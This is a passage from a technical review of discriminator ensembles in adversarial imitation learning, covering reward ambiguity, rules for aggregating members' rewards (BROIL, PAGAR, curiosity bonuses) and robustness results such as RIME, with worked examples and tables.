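ValueWalk's posterior also contained an ambiguity that a discriminator's output can't represent. The expert always headed for the goal, where the true reward was 10. The posterior allowed the goal's reward to be mildly negative, but only if other squares also had negative rewards, because then the expert might have been hurrying to end the episode.

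### Why discriminators can agree when the reward is unknown

The main objection to treating disagreement as a posterior over rewards follows from what discriminators compute:

1. Each member learns to separate the expert's pairs from the current learner's.
2. With unlimited data, enough capacity and complete training, the loss has only one best output for every visited pair, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π).
3. All members therefore give the same output there, whatever their starting weights.
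4. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the density ratio is 1 and every member outputs 0.5.
5. The expert's behaviour still has many possible explanations, including all the rewards that differ by shaping.

The disagreement is then zero even though the reward remains uncertain. At the fork, a perfect learner also takes path A 73% of the time. Five well-trained discriminators would all output 0.5 for both paths, while the Bayesian posterior for r_A would still have a standard deviation of 0.71. Their agreement shows that they have estimated the density ratio well, but it isn't evidence that the reward is known.

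Actual GAIL training may never reach this endpoint. *C-GAIL* (2024) proves that the state in which the policy matches the expert and D equals 0.5 isn't an equilibrium of GAIL's training dynamics. In that state, the constant D gives the policy no direction, but the entropy term in GAIL's objective still pushes it towards more random behaviour. The objection holds regardless, because well-trained members agree on the density ratio for *any* learner, including one that never settles.

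*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) shows that a discriminator may retain little about the task late in training. The paper saved GAIL's discriminator every five iterations and tested the copies on behaviour of varying quality. Early copies identified poor behaviour fairly well, but the final one gave it higher rewards than good behaviour. Several final discriminators might disagree about poor behaviour, which would be a useful warning, but they might also have lost the same information about it.

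### What can an ensemble still tell us?

In practice, demonstrations are limited, and discriminators can disagree even about state-action pairs that the expert or the learner has visited. This disagreement may mean that the density ratio is poorly estimated, especially if each discriminator trains on its own resample of the demonstrations.

Disagreement can also remain high on state-action pairs that nobody has visited. If a robot only needs a warning before it climbs an unfamiliar staircase, the ensemble doesn't have to be a posterior, as long as it disagrees more on the staircase than on the flat floor. And if the robot will stay in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, much of the reward ambiguity has no effect on the best policy.

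A more ambitious reply is to change the discriminator so that it contains a reward. In AIRL, Fu and colleagues use

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned function. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but f equals log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. At the fork, f is −0.31 for path A and −1.31 for path B, so it preserves the expert's preference for A. Every member would learn the same two numbers, however, so the ensemble would still show no uncertainty about the average reward.

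Fu and colleagues then split f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Now the members can learn different rewards. The episode ends after the fork, so f is g − h there. One member could learn rewards of 1 and 0 with h = 1.31, and another could learn rewards of 3 and 2 with h = 3.31. Both fit the data perfectly. Members can also learn different rewards in longer tasks with deterministic transitions, because for any function Ψ, we can add γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to g and subtract Ψ from h without changing f.

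The members' disagreement about g can therefore reflect real reward ambiguity, which makes this the best case for a Bayesian interpretation. But how far apart the members end up depends on their starting weights and on how training changes g and h, so the data don't determine it. Members that all start near zero may well end close together.

Restricting g to depend only on the state removes much of this freedom. Fu and colleagues prove that, in suitable deterministic environments where the true reward also depends only on the state, the restricted g equals the true reward up to a constant. In a test with 16 states and four actions, the restricted g recovered the true reward, while a g that also depended on actions learned a shaped one. The members of an ensemble of restricted discriminators would agree up to a constant, but partly because the designer had ruled out the alternatives. If the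 expert also cared about saving motor effort, which depends on the action, all the members could agree on a wrong reward.

### When an ensemble approximates a posterior

Each member of an ordinary ensemble is trained to find a single peak of the posterior. According to *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, this training doesn't guarantee that the members will differ or that their distribution will approach the posterior in any meaningful limit. Some modified ensembles come closer, and a model with one weight shows why.

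Suppose the prior for the weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.58. The data are then three times as precise as the prior, so the posterior mean is ¾ of the data's estimate and the posterior standard deviation is 0.50. An ordinary ensemble trained to convergence on the data alone has no spread, because every member reaches the same best value.

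One is anchored ensembling, which Pearce and colleagues described in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018). Each member's anchor, the random draw that its weights are pulled towards, comes from the prior. As *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) explains for regression, the strength of the penalty is the variance of the noise in the data divided by the variance of the prior. In the one-weight model, each member ends up at ¾ of the data's estimate plus ¼ of its anchor. The anchors have a standard deviation of 1, so the members have a standard deviation of 0.25, half of what it should be. Giving each member slightly different data, with noise of the right size, raises it to exactly 0.50:

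| Ensemble | Spread without data | Spread with data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Same as the starting weights | 0 |
| Anchored | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Anchored, with noise added to the data | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An anchored ensemble is therefore exact for a weight that the data don't affect, such as the discriminator's weight on step height when every floor is flat, but it can be too confident about other weights. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) reports that Pearce and colleagues proved their method exact under two conditions, which neural networks only partly meet. In their tests, the method's uncertainty was still very close to that of a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior can serve as a reference.

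*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines both sources of variation. Each ensemble member has a fixed random prior function and trains on resampled data. The paper's supporting analysis covers linear models, so the Bayesian interpretation is an approximation for deep networks.

Repulsive ensembles are guaranteed to reach the posterior only as the number of members grows to infinity. The versions that compare members' outputs do so on batches of training inputs. Discriminators trained this way would be pushed to give different outputs on the flat floor, which would affect their rewards for stairs only indirectly, if at all.

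These results assume a fixed dataset, but a discriminator's data change whenever the policy does. More importantly, an anchored or repulsive ensemble of ordinary discriminators would approximate a posterior over the *density ratio*. For the ensemble to approximate a posterior over rewards, each member must represent a complete reward function, and its training loss must measure how well that reward explains the expert's actions. One could, for example, train K Q-networks on the likelihood from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with resampled demonstrations and anchors drawn from a prior. Each network would then imply a reward through the equation ValueWalk uses.

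### How to test the uncertainty estimates

In a very small environment, such as Choi and Kim's five-state chain, we can calculate the posterior directly and check an ensemble against it. If each state's reward can take one of 11 values between −1 and 1, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible reward functions. A computer can find the optimal Q-values for each, calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations and normalise the results, without sampling.

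The test could run as follows:

1. Draw a true reward function at random from the 161,051 and generate demonstrations with a known β.
2. Compute the exact posterior from those demonstrations.
3. Train several ensembles on the same demonstrations, including ordinary discriminators, discriminators with resampled data, and AIRL-style discriminators with anchors. Models this small are cheap, so each ensemble can have 50 members or more.
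4. For the ensembles that contain explicit rewards, check how often the members' 90% intervals include the true reward.
5. Repeat this for 200 true rewards, and again with 10, 100 and 10,000 demonstrated steps.

With 200 repetitions, the measured coverage for a given state would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. The test should also compare the widths of the ensemble's intervals with those of the exact posterior, because an ensemble that ignored the demonstrations and returned random draws from the prior would also have about 90% coverage.

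Ordinary discriminators' logits aren't in units of reward, so for them we can instead check whether disagreement is highest where the exact posterior is widest, and how both change with more demonstrations. Adding the same number to all five rewards never changes the expert's choices, so the exact posterior should stop narrowing at some point. If the objection above is right, the ordinary discriminators' disagreement on visited pairs will keep falling towards zero. AIRL-style discriminators could keep disagreeing, and the test would show whether they do so by the right amount.

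A natural next step would be to use the 8×8 gridworlds from Bajgar and colleagues' work on QVIRL, which have 64 unknown rewards, with ValueWalk samples in place of the exact posterior. Their baselines included an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks to test whether ensembling alone offers similar benefits, but their table of posterior quality omits it and covers only ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL.

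## How should the members' rewards be combined?

A policy trains on one reward per step, so an ensemble needs an aggregation rule to combine its K members' rewards. The choice of rule matters mainly when the members disagree, because it can give a disputed step a higher or lower reward than a step they agree on.

### One disputed action under seven rules

Suppose three discriminators score two actions with GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D). They disagree about action A, with D equal to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but all three give action B 0.75. In the table, r̄ is the mean of the members' rewards and σ is their standard deviation, computed with K in the denominator.

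| Aggregation rule | Formula | Action A | Action B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | r̄ | 1.57 | 1.39 | A |
| Reward of the mean probability | −log(1 − mean of D) | 1.00 | 1.39 | B |
| Mean log-odds | mean of log[D/(1 − D)] | 0.73 | 1.10 | B |
| Minimum | smallest reward | 0.11 | 1.39 | B |
| Mean minus a penalty, λ = 1 | r̄ − λσ | 0.53 | 1.39 | B |
| Mean plus a bonus, λ = 1 | r̄ + λσ | 2.61 | 1.39 | A |
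| One member sampled per episode | reward of a random member | 2.30 or 0.11 | 1.39 | A in two episodes out of three |

A wins under the mean reward because −log(1 − D) gets steeper as D rises. Two members each gain 0.92 in reward as D goes from 0.75 to 0.9, which together outweighs the 1.28 lost by the one member whose D falls from 0.75 to 0.1. Bayes-GAIL uses the mean reward, and so do methods that average over saved copies of one discriminator.

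The preference for A depends on the reward formula. With log D as the reward, the mean is −0.84 for A and −0.29 for B, so B is preferred. When disagreements are small, averaging −log(1 − D) gives a reward that exceeds the reward at the mean logit by about ½D(1 − D) times the variance of the logits. Averaging log D lowers the reward by the same amount, and averaging the log-odds leaves it unchanged. Someone who switches from −log(1 − D) to log D to remove the bonus for staying alive therefore also switches from rewarding disagreement to penalizing it, perhaps without noticing.

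λ sets how cautious the penalty is, and in this example B scores higher than A once λ exceeds about 0.18. The minimum has no such setting, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the correct value, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below it.

### Why the mean reward ignores disagreement

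Hold the K reward functions fixed, and let J(π, r) be a policy's expected return under reward r. As with a posterior over rewards, the average return over the members equals the return under their mean reward:

(1/K) Σₖ J(π, rₖ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σ ρ_π(s,a) rₖ(s,a) / (1 − γ) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) r̄(s,a) / (1 − γ) = J(π, r̄)

where the sums without an index run over all state-action pairs. A risk-neutral policy, which cares only about expected return, therefore uses nothing from the ensemble except r̄. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 for a step have the same effect as rewards of −8, 1 and 10.

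This is compatible with A's win in the table. Disagreement about D raised A's mean reward because −log(1 − D) is curved, but once we know the mean reward, the spread of rewards has no further influence. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) show that the gradient that trains the policy is likewise the ordinary gradient for the mean reward when risk has no weight.

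This result also holds when one member is sampled per episode, if the policy has no information about which one. The average update is then the same as for r̄, but individual updates are noisier. Sampling changes behaviour only if the agent first optimises a policy for the sampled reward and then follows that policy for a whole episode, as in posterior sampling, an exploration method in reinforcement learning.

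In adversarial training the rewards aren't fixed, so disagreement can still have indirect effects through the behaviour all members train on. But for the policy to respond to the disagreement itself, the rule for combining the rewards must be nonlinear.

### Steps or whole trajectories?

Most implementations apply such a rule at every step, which can reject a plan that has the highest return under every member. Suppose that two members score a two-step plan, without discounting. One gives rewards of 3 and 0, and the other gives 0 and 3. Both give an alternative plan a reward of 1 at each step. The first plan returns 3 under either member and the alternative returns 2, so the first is better whichever member is right. Yet the stepwise minimum gives the first plan a total of 0 and the alternative 2. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean at each step gives the same totals.

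Shaping can produce this kind of disagreement because the amounts it adds to single steps cancel along a trajectory. A rule that compares whole returns avoids the problem. It also needs no extra interaction with the environment, since the K rewards for each step are already available and only have to be summed separately for each member.

### Caution: BROIL and PG-BROIL

The best-developed cautious rule compares whole returns. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL, which starts from a posterior over reward functions and looks for the policy that maximises

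w · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − w) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well the policy does under it, for example by its expected return. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α share of reward functions. With α = 0.95 and 2,000 sampled rewards, it averages over the worst 100. The weight w (λ in the paper) ranges from 0, which is fully cautious, to 1, which gives the mean reward.

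Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst reward makes an agent absurdly cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. A cleaning robot would avoid every unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava.

In one of their tests, a factory can replace a machine's parts or leave them alone. Leaving them alone costs little on average, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. With w = 1 the best policy never replaces anything, while with w = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate weights lowered the expected return slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

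In another test, the only demonstration crosses white squares and avoids red ones, but it doesn't show how bad red is. The agent may start where a shortcut to the exit crosses red. With w = 0, the policy that maximised return in the worst cases still crossed one red square, because white squares probably carry a penalty too and the detour is longer. Brown and colleagues got a policy that avoided all red squares by defining ψ as the policy's return minus the expert's return. Rewards that penalise red heavily then count as the worst cases, since the expert never stepped on it.

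For rewards learned from demonstrations, subtracting the expert's return also cancels shaping terms and, if all episodes have the same length, any constant added to every step's reward. Without the subtraction, a reward function could count as a worst case merely because all its values are low.

BROIL solves for the policy by linear programming, which requires a finite set of states and a known model of the environment. PG-BROIL, the method from Javed and colleagues, removes both requirements:

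1. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
2. Compute the average return of these trajectories under each sampled reward function.
3. Find the reward functions that make up the worst 1 − α share.
4. Weight each reward function by its probability times w, or times w + (1 − w)/(1 − α) if it belongs to the worst share.
5. Improve the policy on the weighted rewards, then return to step 1.

With ten equally likely rewards, α = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the reward under which the policy does worst gets a weight of 0.55 and the other nine get 0.05 each. Which reward is worst can change after every update, so a policy that starts doing badly under one reward soon trains mostly on that reward.

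In one experiment, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border region. The posterior came from three ranked pairs of demonstrations, which left it unclear whether the robot was supposed to collect rubbish or just stay in the white area. The robot trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode on average, compared with 2.2 for GAIL and 1.6 for Bayesian REX, which computes the same kind of posterior but trains on its mean reward. Javed and colleagues explain that the mean reward valued being in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so the robot could earn a high reward by staying there. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative value, which made idling there risky, so PG-BROIL's caution made the robot more active.

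The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative because PG-BROIL uses the same source for its posterior but a different objective. The comparison with GAIL is less even because GAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair and no rankings. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best value of w, which a user without access to the true reward couldn't have identified this way. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7, but these results come from only three training runs. Values of w near 0 sometimes made training unstable. In a navigation task, w = 0 did worse than w = 0.2 on both average and worst-case return.

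None of these experiments used discriminators as the reward hypotheses. K discriminators could replace the posterior samples, but five members are too few to have a meaningful tail. At α = 0.95, the CVaR of five equally weighted returns is the lowest return. The policy would also hedge only against reward ambiguity that shows up as disagreement among the discriminators.

### Unlucky trajectories are a different risk

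Some versions of GAIL, called risk-averse or risk-sensitive, also use CVaR, but they apply it to trajectories rather than to ensemble members. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, minimise a policy's expected cost on the condition that its CVaR is no worse than the expert's. Their CVaR is the average cost of the costliest trajectories under one cost function. It measures the damage from bad luck, such as a gust of wind, when there is no uncertainty about what counts as damage. An earlier method, RAIL, has a similar aim.

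An example with two policies and two equally likely candidate rewards shows the difference. Policy X always returns 10 under one reward and always returns 0 under the other. Policy Y returns 10 or 0 with equal probability under both. Both policies average 5. A method that measures risk over trajectories under a single reward assigns no risk to X and high risk to Y. BROIL measures risk over expected returns across the candidate rewards, so it assigns risk to X, whose expected return could be 0, and none to Y, whose expected return is 5 under either reward.

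In the rubbish-collecting task, where the reward was the main unknown, RAIL collected 1.1 pieces, fewer than plain GAIL. Javed and colleagues attribute this to RAIL's focus on random outcomes under a single discriminator. A robot can face both random outcomes and uncertainty about the reward, and a rule that addresses one does not protect against the other.

### PAGAR: searching for the reward that embarrasses the policy most

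BROIL needs samples from a posterior. PAGAR replaces them with a search. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, consider every reward function that explains the demonstrations to at least a chosen standard δ, and train a policy to minimise its largest regret over that set:

min over π, max over r in the set: [max over π′ of J(π′, r)] − J(π, r)

Regret is how much less return the policy gets than the best policy for the same reward. Using regret removes shaping terms, as subtracting the expert's return does. It also keeps a reward that no policy can do well under from dominating the combination.

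Zhou and Li illustrate the method with a small task in which the agent must reach each of two states with probability at least 0.5. At the start it chooses between two actions, and it succeeds only if it takes the second between 50% and about 70% of the time. The reward that best fits the demonstrations gives value to only one of the target states. The optimal policy for this reward always takes the second action and fails because it reaches the other target with probability below 0.25. Once δ is low enough to admit rewards that fit somewhat less well, the minimax policy mixes the two actions in a proportion that succeeds.

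In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and one reward network. The antagonist policy learns to maximize the current reward. The protagonist, which is the desired policy, learns from both its own trajectories and the antagonist's. Training then updates the reward network to widen the gap between the two policies' returns, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations. PAGAR therefore never stores the set of rewards as an ensemble. Applying the same minimax rule to K discriminators would require one antagonist per discriminator, since each reward has its own best policy.

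*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the work by Zhou and Li, combines PAGAR with several imitation methods. Adding PAGAR to GAIL and a variant of GAIL reduced the practice needed to learn small navigation tasks. Zhou and Li also added it to RECOIL, a method that learns from stored data, and tested the combination on four simulated robots. The score rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on HalfCheetah and from 113.3 to 121 on Ant, but stayed at 108.4 on Walker2d.

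The theory guarantees an acceptable policy only if the set contains a reward that fits the real task and some policy has low regret under every reward in the set. Both conditions depend on δ. If δ is too strict, the set may exclude every suitable reward, and if it is too loose, no policy can do well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li recommend starting strict and adjusting δ based on the results, which requires a way to judge success without the reward.

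### Curiosity: paying the learner to visit disputed states

A cautious rule lowers the reward where the members disagree, so the learner avoids those states, collects no data there, and the disagreement persists. In a simulator, where falls do no damage, it may be better to raise the reward where the members disagree so that the learner explores those states.

*MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) makes the clearest theoretical case for such a bonus. Its learner sees the expert's states but not the actions, so it has to discover how to reach those states. It trains two neural networks from different starting weights to predict the next state. The bonus b(s,a) is the distance between their predictions, divided by the largest such distance in past data. If f(s) is the discriminator's penalty for a state, the policy trains to minimise f(s) − b(s,a). The bonus offsets the penalty for behaving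 unlike the expert where the environment model is unreliable, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that after T practice episodes of length H, the best policy so far is expected to cost more than the expert by at most a constant times

H^2.5 √(I_T / T) + H √(ln(TH|F|) / N)

I_T measures how much there is to learn about the environment, |F| is the number of possible discriminators and N is the number of expert samples. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, I_T grows only logarithmically with T, so four times as much practice roughly halves the first term. Curiosity makes up for missing knowledge of the environment, but only more expert data can reduce the second term.

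The proof assumes that the true cost is among the possible discriminators and that the uncertainty estimate bounds the model's error. Two small networks don't guarantee that. Still, removing the bonus slowed learning or kept the agent from reaching the expert's level in most of the five simulated tasks.

The disagreement in MobILE is between models of the *environment*. DISDAIN, which Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, uses disagreement between discriminators, though for a different purpose. Its agent has no expert. It draws a random skill number, acts for a while and earns reward if a discriminator can guess the number from the state where it ends up. In a new state the discriminator guesses badly, so the ordinary reward discourages exploration. DISDAIN trains several discriminators from different starting weights and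 adds the bonus

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a prediction. Suppose that there are two skills and two discriminators. If both discriminators predict 50:50, each term is 1 bit and the bonus is zero. They are unsure, but they agree. If one is 99% confident in the first skill and the other is 99% confident in the second, the average prediction is still 50:50, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The bonus is then 0.92 bits. Applied to the expert-or-learner question in the opening example, the formula would give 0.48 bits for action A and zero for B.

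In a grid of four rooms with 104 squares, agents without a bonus learned fewer than 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room. DISDAIN roughly tripled the number of skills with two discriminators. A bonus based on visit counts did about as well there, but it isn't practical for games with huge numbers of states. DISDAIN also increased the number of skills on 57 Atari games, using 40 small discriminators on top of a shared network. Ensembles whose discriminators each had more separate layers never converged.

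Strouse and colleagues also ran the ensemble without the bonus, averaging its members' predictions. This helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from rewarding disagreement.

The same bonus may not work for GAIL. When MobILE's agent tries something new, it observes the true next state. When DISDAIN's agent does, the skill it was performing is known, so the discriminators receive a correct label. GAIL's discriminators only get another example labelled "learner", so the bonus disappears even though they have received no new evidence about the expert.

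A curiosity bonus could still help GAIL in a narrower way. It may cause the policy to try a recovery step that the discriminators underrate. If the step leads back to a normal walk, the high rewards that follow will show that it was worth taking. The learner gains information about the environment this way, as in MobILE.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add two bonuses to a GAIL-style reward without using a discriminator ensemble. One favours state-action pairs that are unlike the learner's recent experience, and the other favours transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. They prove that the average regret for the combined objective shrinks towards zero with practice. The best policy for that objective differs from the expert's by design, because they want to surpass the expert, and they report doing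 so on Atari games and simulated robots. This objective would be a poor fit for a task where the demonstrations show how to stay safe.

### Spreading behaviour over the possible rewards

A method from June 2026 uses uncertainty to make behaviour more varied. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, sample n responses from a policy and score them by

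E over rewards R: [max over the n responses of R(response)]

The new objective counts only the best response under each possible reward function, so it helps to have a good response for each. Suppose that one of two answers is right, with equal probability, and that the policy gives the first answer with probability p. Under the mean reward, the expected score is 0.5 for every p. With two attempts, the new objective is ½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²], which rises from 0.5 at p = 1 to 0.75 at p = ½.

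GX-Chen and colleagues compared their method with pessimistic ensembles by training a language model on maths problems with eight judges. Six, three or one of the judges had the right answer, depending on the setting. In all three settings, the new method was more robust than training on the mean reward, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

The pessimistic rules may have performed poorly because they can give a correct answer no more reward than a wrong one. Each judge gives a reward of 1 or 0, so if even one judge is wrong, the minimum for the correct answer is 0, the same as for any other answer. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean can be worse. If three of eight judges accept the correct answer, its mean is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.48, so it scores −0.11, while an answer that no judge accepts scores 0. With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule gives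 a negative score to any answer accepted by at least one judge but fewer than half.

A discriminator's reward varies continuously, so the effect would usually be less extreme in imitation learning. But the same problem can arise if only a minority of members give a high reward to a good but unusual step.

The experiment used single responses to questions rather than long sequences of actions, and the objective assumes that several attempts are useful. If the first answer is right with probability 0.75, the best policy for two attempts gives it 75% of the time. At least one attempt is right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for a policy that always gives the first answer. But on a single attempt, the varied policy is right only 62.5% of the time. A language model can often offer several answers for someone to choose from, but a robot crossing a staircase usually gets one attempt.

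## Does an ensemble make imitation more robust?

Imitation can be robust in four ways. Training can be stable, so that the policy keeps improving. The method can tolerate few or faulty demonstrations. The finished policy can cope with disturbances such as sensor noise or a heavier load. And the reward's errors can be hard for the policy to exploit. An ensemble could help with all four, but researchers have tested it most thoroughly on the last. Those tests used language models, where the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains.

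### Stable training

A discriminator's reward is noisy even when the policy doesn't change. In experiments with adversarial motion priors, *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) found that rewards varied widely between runs of an unchanged policy. Averaging several discriminators should remove the noise specific to each network, but it can't remove the noise they share from training against the same changing policy. The clearest measured benefit is still from Bayes-GAIL, in which policies for the larger simulated robots needed less practice with five discriminators than with one.

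*SENSOR* (2024), a method for imitating from camera images in which the learner also controls its own viewpoint, uses an ensemble for the same purpose. Each round updates only some of the discriminators, to keep them from adapting to one another, while the policy's reward uses all of them. The discriminators left out of a round were therefore last trained against an older policy, as in a snapshot ensemble. The reward also uses the variance between members, and part of that variance will come from this lag.

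Regularising one discriminator takes far less computation than training five. Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of doing so in their study of more than 500,000 agents. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, did best overall. The gradient penalty, which holds the discriminator's slope near a target value, came close behind, as did two standard methods, dropout and weight decay. Regularisers made little or no difference on the four easiest robots, but they mattered on the humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered hand. The study doesn't show whether five discriminators beat one that is well regularised, because none of the seven methods was an ensemble of separately trained discriminators.

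The study also gives a reason to distrust small comparisons. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Someone who adds an ensemble but keeps the discriminator's learning rate too high might credit the ensemble with fixing a problem that a lower rate would have fixed without it.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward needs a Lipschitz constraint, which requires that a function's output change by at most L times the change in its input. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, found that versions of GAIL that reuse old experience learned nothing without this constraint, at least on the modest hardware they used. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same environments with no explicit regulariser. Blondé and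 colleagues reply that the successful alternatives to the constraint also smooth the network, since dropout at rate r multiplies a layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. This explains the dropout results but not the runs without an explicit regulariser, where Orsini and colleagues suspect that the very low learning rate had a regularising effect.

Smoothness constraints that stabilize training also limit disagreement between discriminators, which a cautious aggregation rule depends on. Suppose two discriminators agree on a step on the flat floor, and neither logit can change by more than 1 per unit of distance. One unit away, their logits can differ by at most 2, whatever their starting weights. Halving the slope limit halves this maximum.

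### A bounded reward

Changing the reward formula is cheaper still. The formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search, called DAIL, is

r = ½ · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

where x is the discriminator's logit. Unlike GAIL's reward, it always lies between 0 and 1. In the game used for the search, most logits fell between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching down to −2. GAIL's reward changes about half as much between −2 and −1 as it does between −1 and 0. For DAIL the proportion is about a seventh, so differences among bad steps add less noise. On a simulated robot, policies trained with DAIL also became more decisive, and their randomness fell almost to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

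The advantage carried over to games outside the search and to a different reinforcement learning algorithm. On simulated robots it was smaller, and the median score was slightly below that of the log-odds reward. It also depended on the regulariser. These are average scores on three simple arcade games, one of them the game used for the search, with the expert at 1:

| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | DAIL's reward |
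|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, the best choice in the larger study, was by far the worst for GAIL's reward here. Orsini and colleagues tested robots rather than arcade games, and Chirra and colleagues took their settings from that study without retuning them for the games, so the ranking of regularisers may not generalise across tasks.

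A bounded reward would also reduce the damage a single overconfident discriminator can do to an ensemble, even without a penalty on disagreement. If four discriminators give a step 0.5 and a fifth gives it 0.9999, GAIL's mean reward is 2.40, about 3.5 times what it would be if all five gave 0.5. With DAIL's reward, which can't exceed 1, the mean is 0.40, or 1.6 times its value in that case.

### Few or faulty demonstrations

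Giving the discriminators different starting weights does little to help when demonstrations are scarce, because they all train on the same few steps and learn the same accidental patterns. Training each discriminator on a different sample of whole recordings could help when some recordings are faulty. Suppose one of ten recordings contains a stumble, and each of five discriminators trains on a different two. Only one discriminator learns to reward stumbling, and the median of the five rewards would largely ignore it. The drawback is that each discriminator sees only a fifth of the data. The Bayes-GAIL experiments don't test this, because Jeon and colleagues varied the amount of practice and kept the demonstrations fixed.

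Recordings of people cause other problems, because a person may pause to think before acting or stop slightly before the task is complete. On the two tasks where Orsini and colleagues had such recordings, regularisation helped more than it did with artificial experts, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. This suggests that discriminators easily overfit to one person's quirks. Five large discriminators trained on the same recordings could all overfit to the same quirks, and then their average would too. The best regulariser on these tasks was a loss that treats the learner's steps as unlabelled instead of wrong, which makes sense because a good learner often does what the expert would have done.

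### Disturbances after training

Only the policy runs after training, so an ensemble can protect it from disturbances only through the rewards it gave during training. One way is to make the reward smooth. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) found the small change to each training state that most altered the discriminator's output, and penalised the discriminator in proportion to the size of that effect. They then tested the policies on three simulated robots with noise added to the observations. The policies performed better with this noise than those from GAIL or a version of GAIL trained with noise. Applying the same kind of penalty directly to the policy also worked.

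Their theory explains how smoothness could pass from the reward to the policy. If the reward's slope is at most L, the slope of the optimal action values with respect to the state is at most

√N · L · (1 + γC + (γC)² + …)

Here N is the number of state dimensions, and C is the most that a push's effect on a later reward can be multiplied by if the push comes one step earlier. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the sum in brackets is 100. Once C exceeds about 1.01, the sum is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. C may well be that large for a robot that a small push can topple.

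Averaging discriminators could also smooth the reward, but mainly in directions that the data don't determine. In the flat-floor example, the members' weights on step height were 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and −0.7. Their mean is 0.1, so the average logit hardly changes with step height, although most of the individual logits do. In directions that the data determine, the members have nearly the same slope, so averaging hardly changes it. Memarian and colleagues' penalty smooths the reward in both kinds of direction.

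### RIME: many discriminators, many experts

The strongest results for using several discriminators come from Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*. Their method, RIME, prepares a policy for changes in physics:

1. Choose N versions of the environment, for example with gravity at 50% and 150% of normal, and record an expert trained in each.
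2. Let the learner practise in all N versions.
3. For every environment i and expert j, train a discriminator Dᵢⱼ to tell the learner's behaviour in environment i from expert j's. This takes N² discriminators.
4. Reward each step in environment i with the smallest value of −log(1 − Dᵢⱼ) across the experts.

With N = 2, there are four discriminators, two for each environment. The minimum rule is applied across experts, so if an environment's two discriminators score a step 0.7 and 0.4, the step earns the lower of the two rewards, 0.51 instead of 1.20.

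Chae and colleagues trained policies at 50% and 150% gravity and tested them at 21 settings in between. Each cell gives the mean return over these settings, followed by the lowest:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
| RIME with shared layers | 2,858 / 2,333 | 4,539 / 4,236 | 4,293 / 3,803 | 4,389 / 3,872 |
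| Worst expert chosen per environment | 2,020 / 1,354 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,788 / 2,715 |
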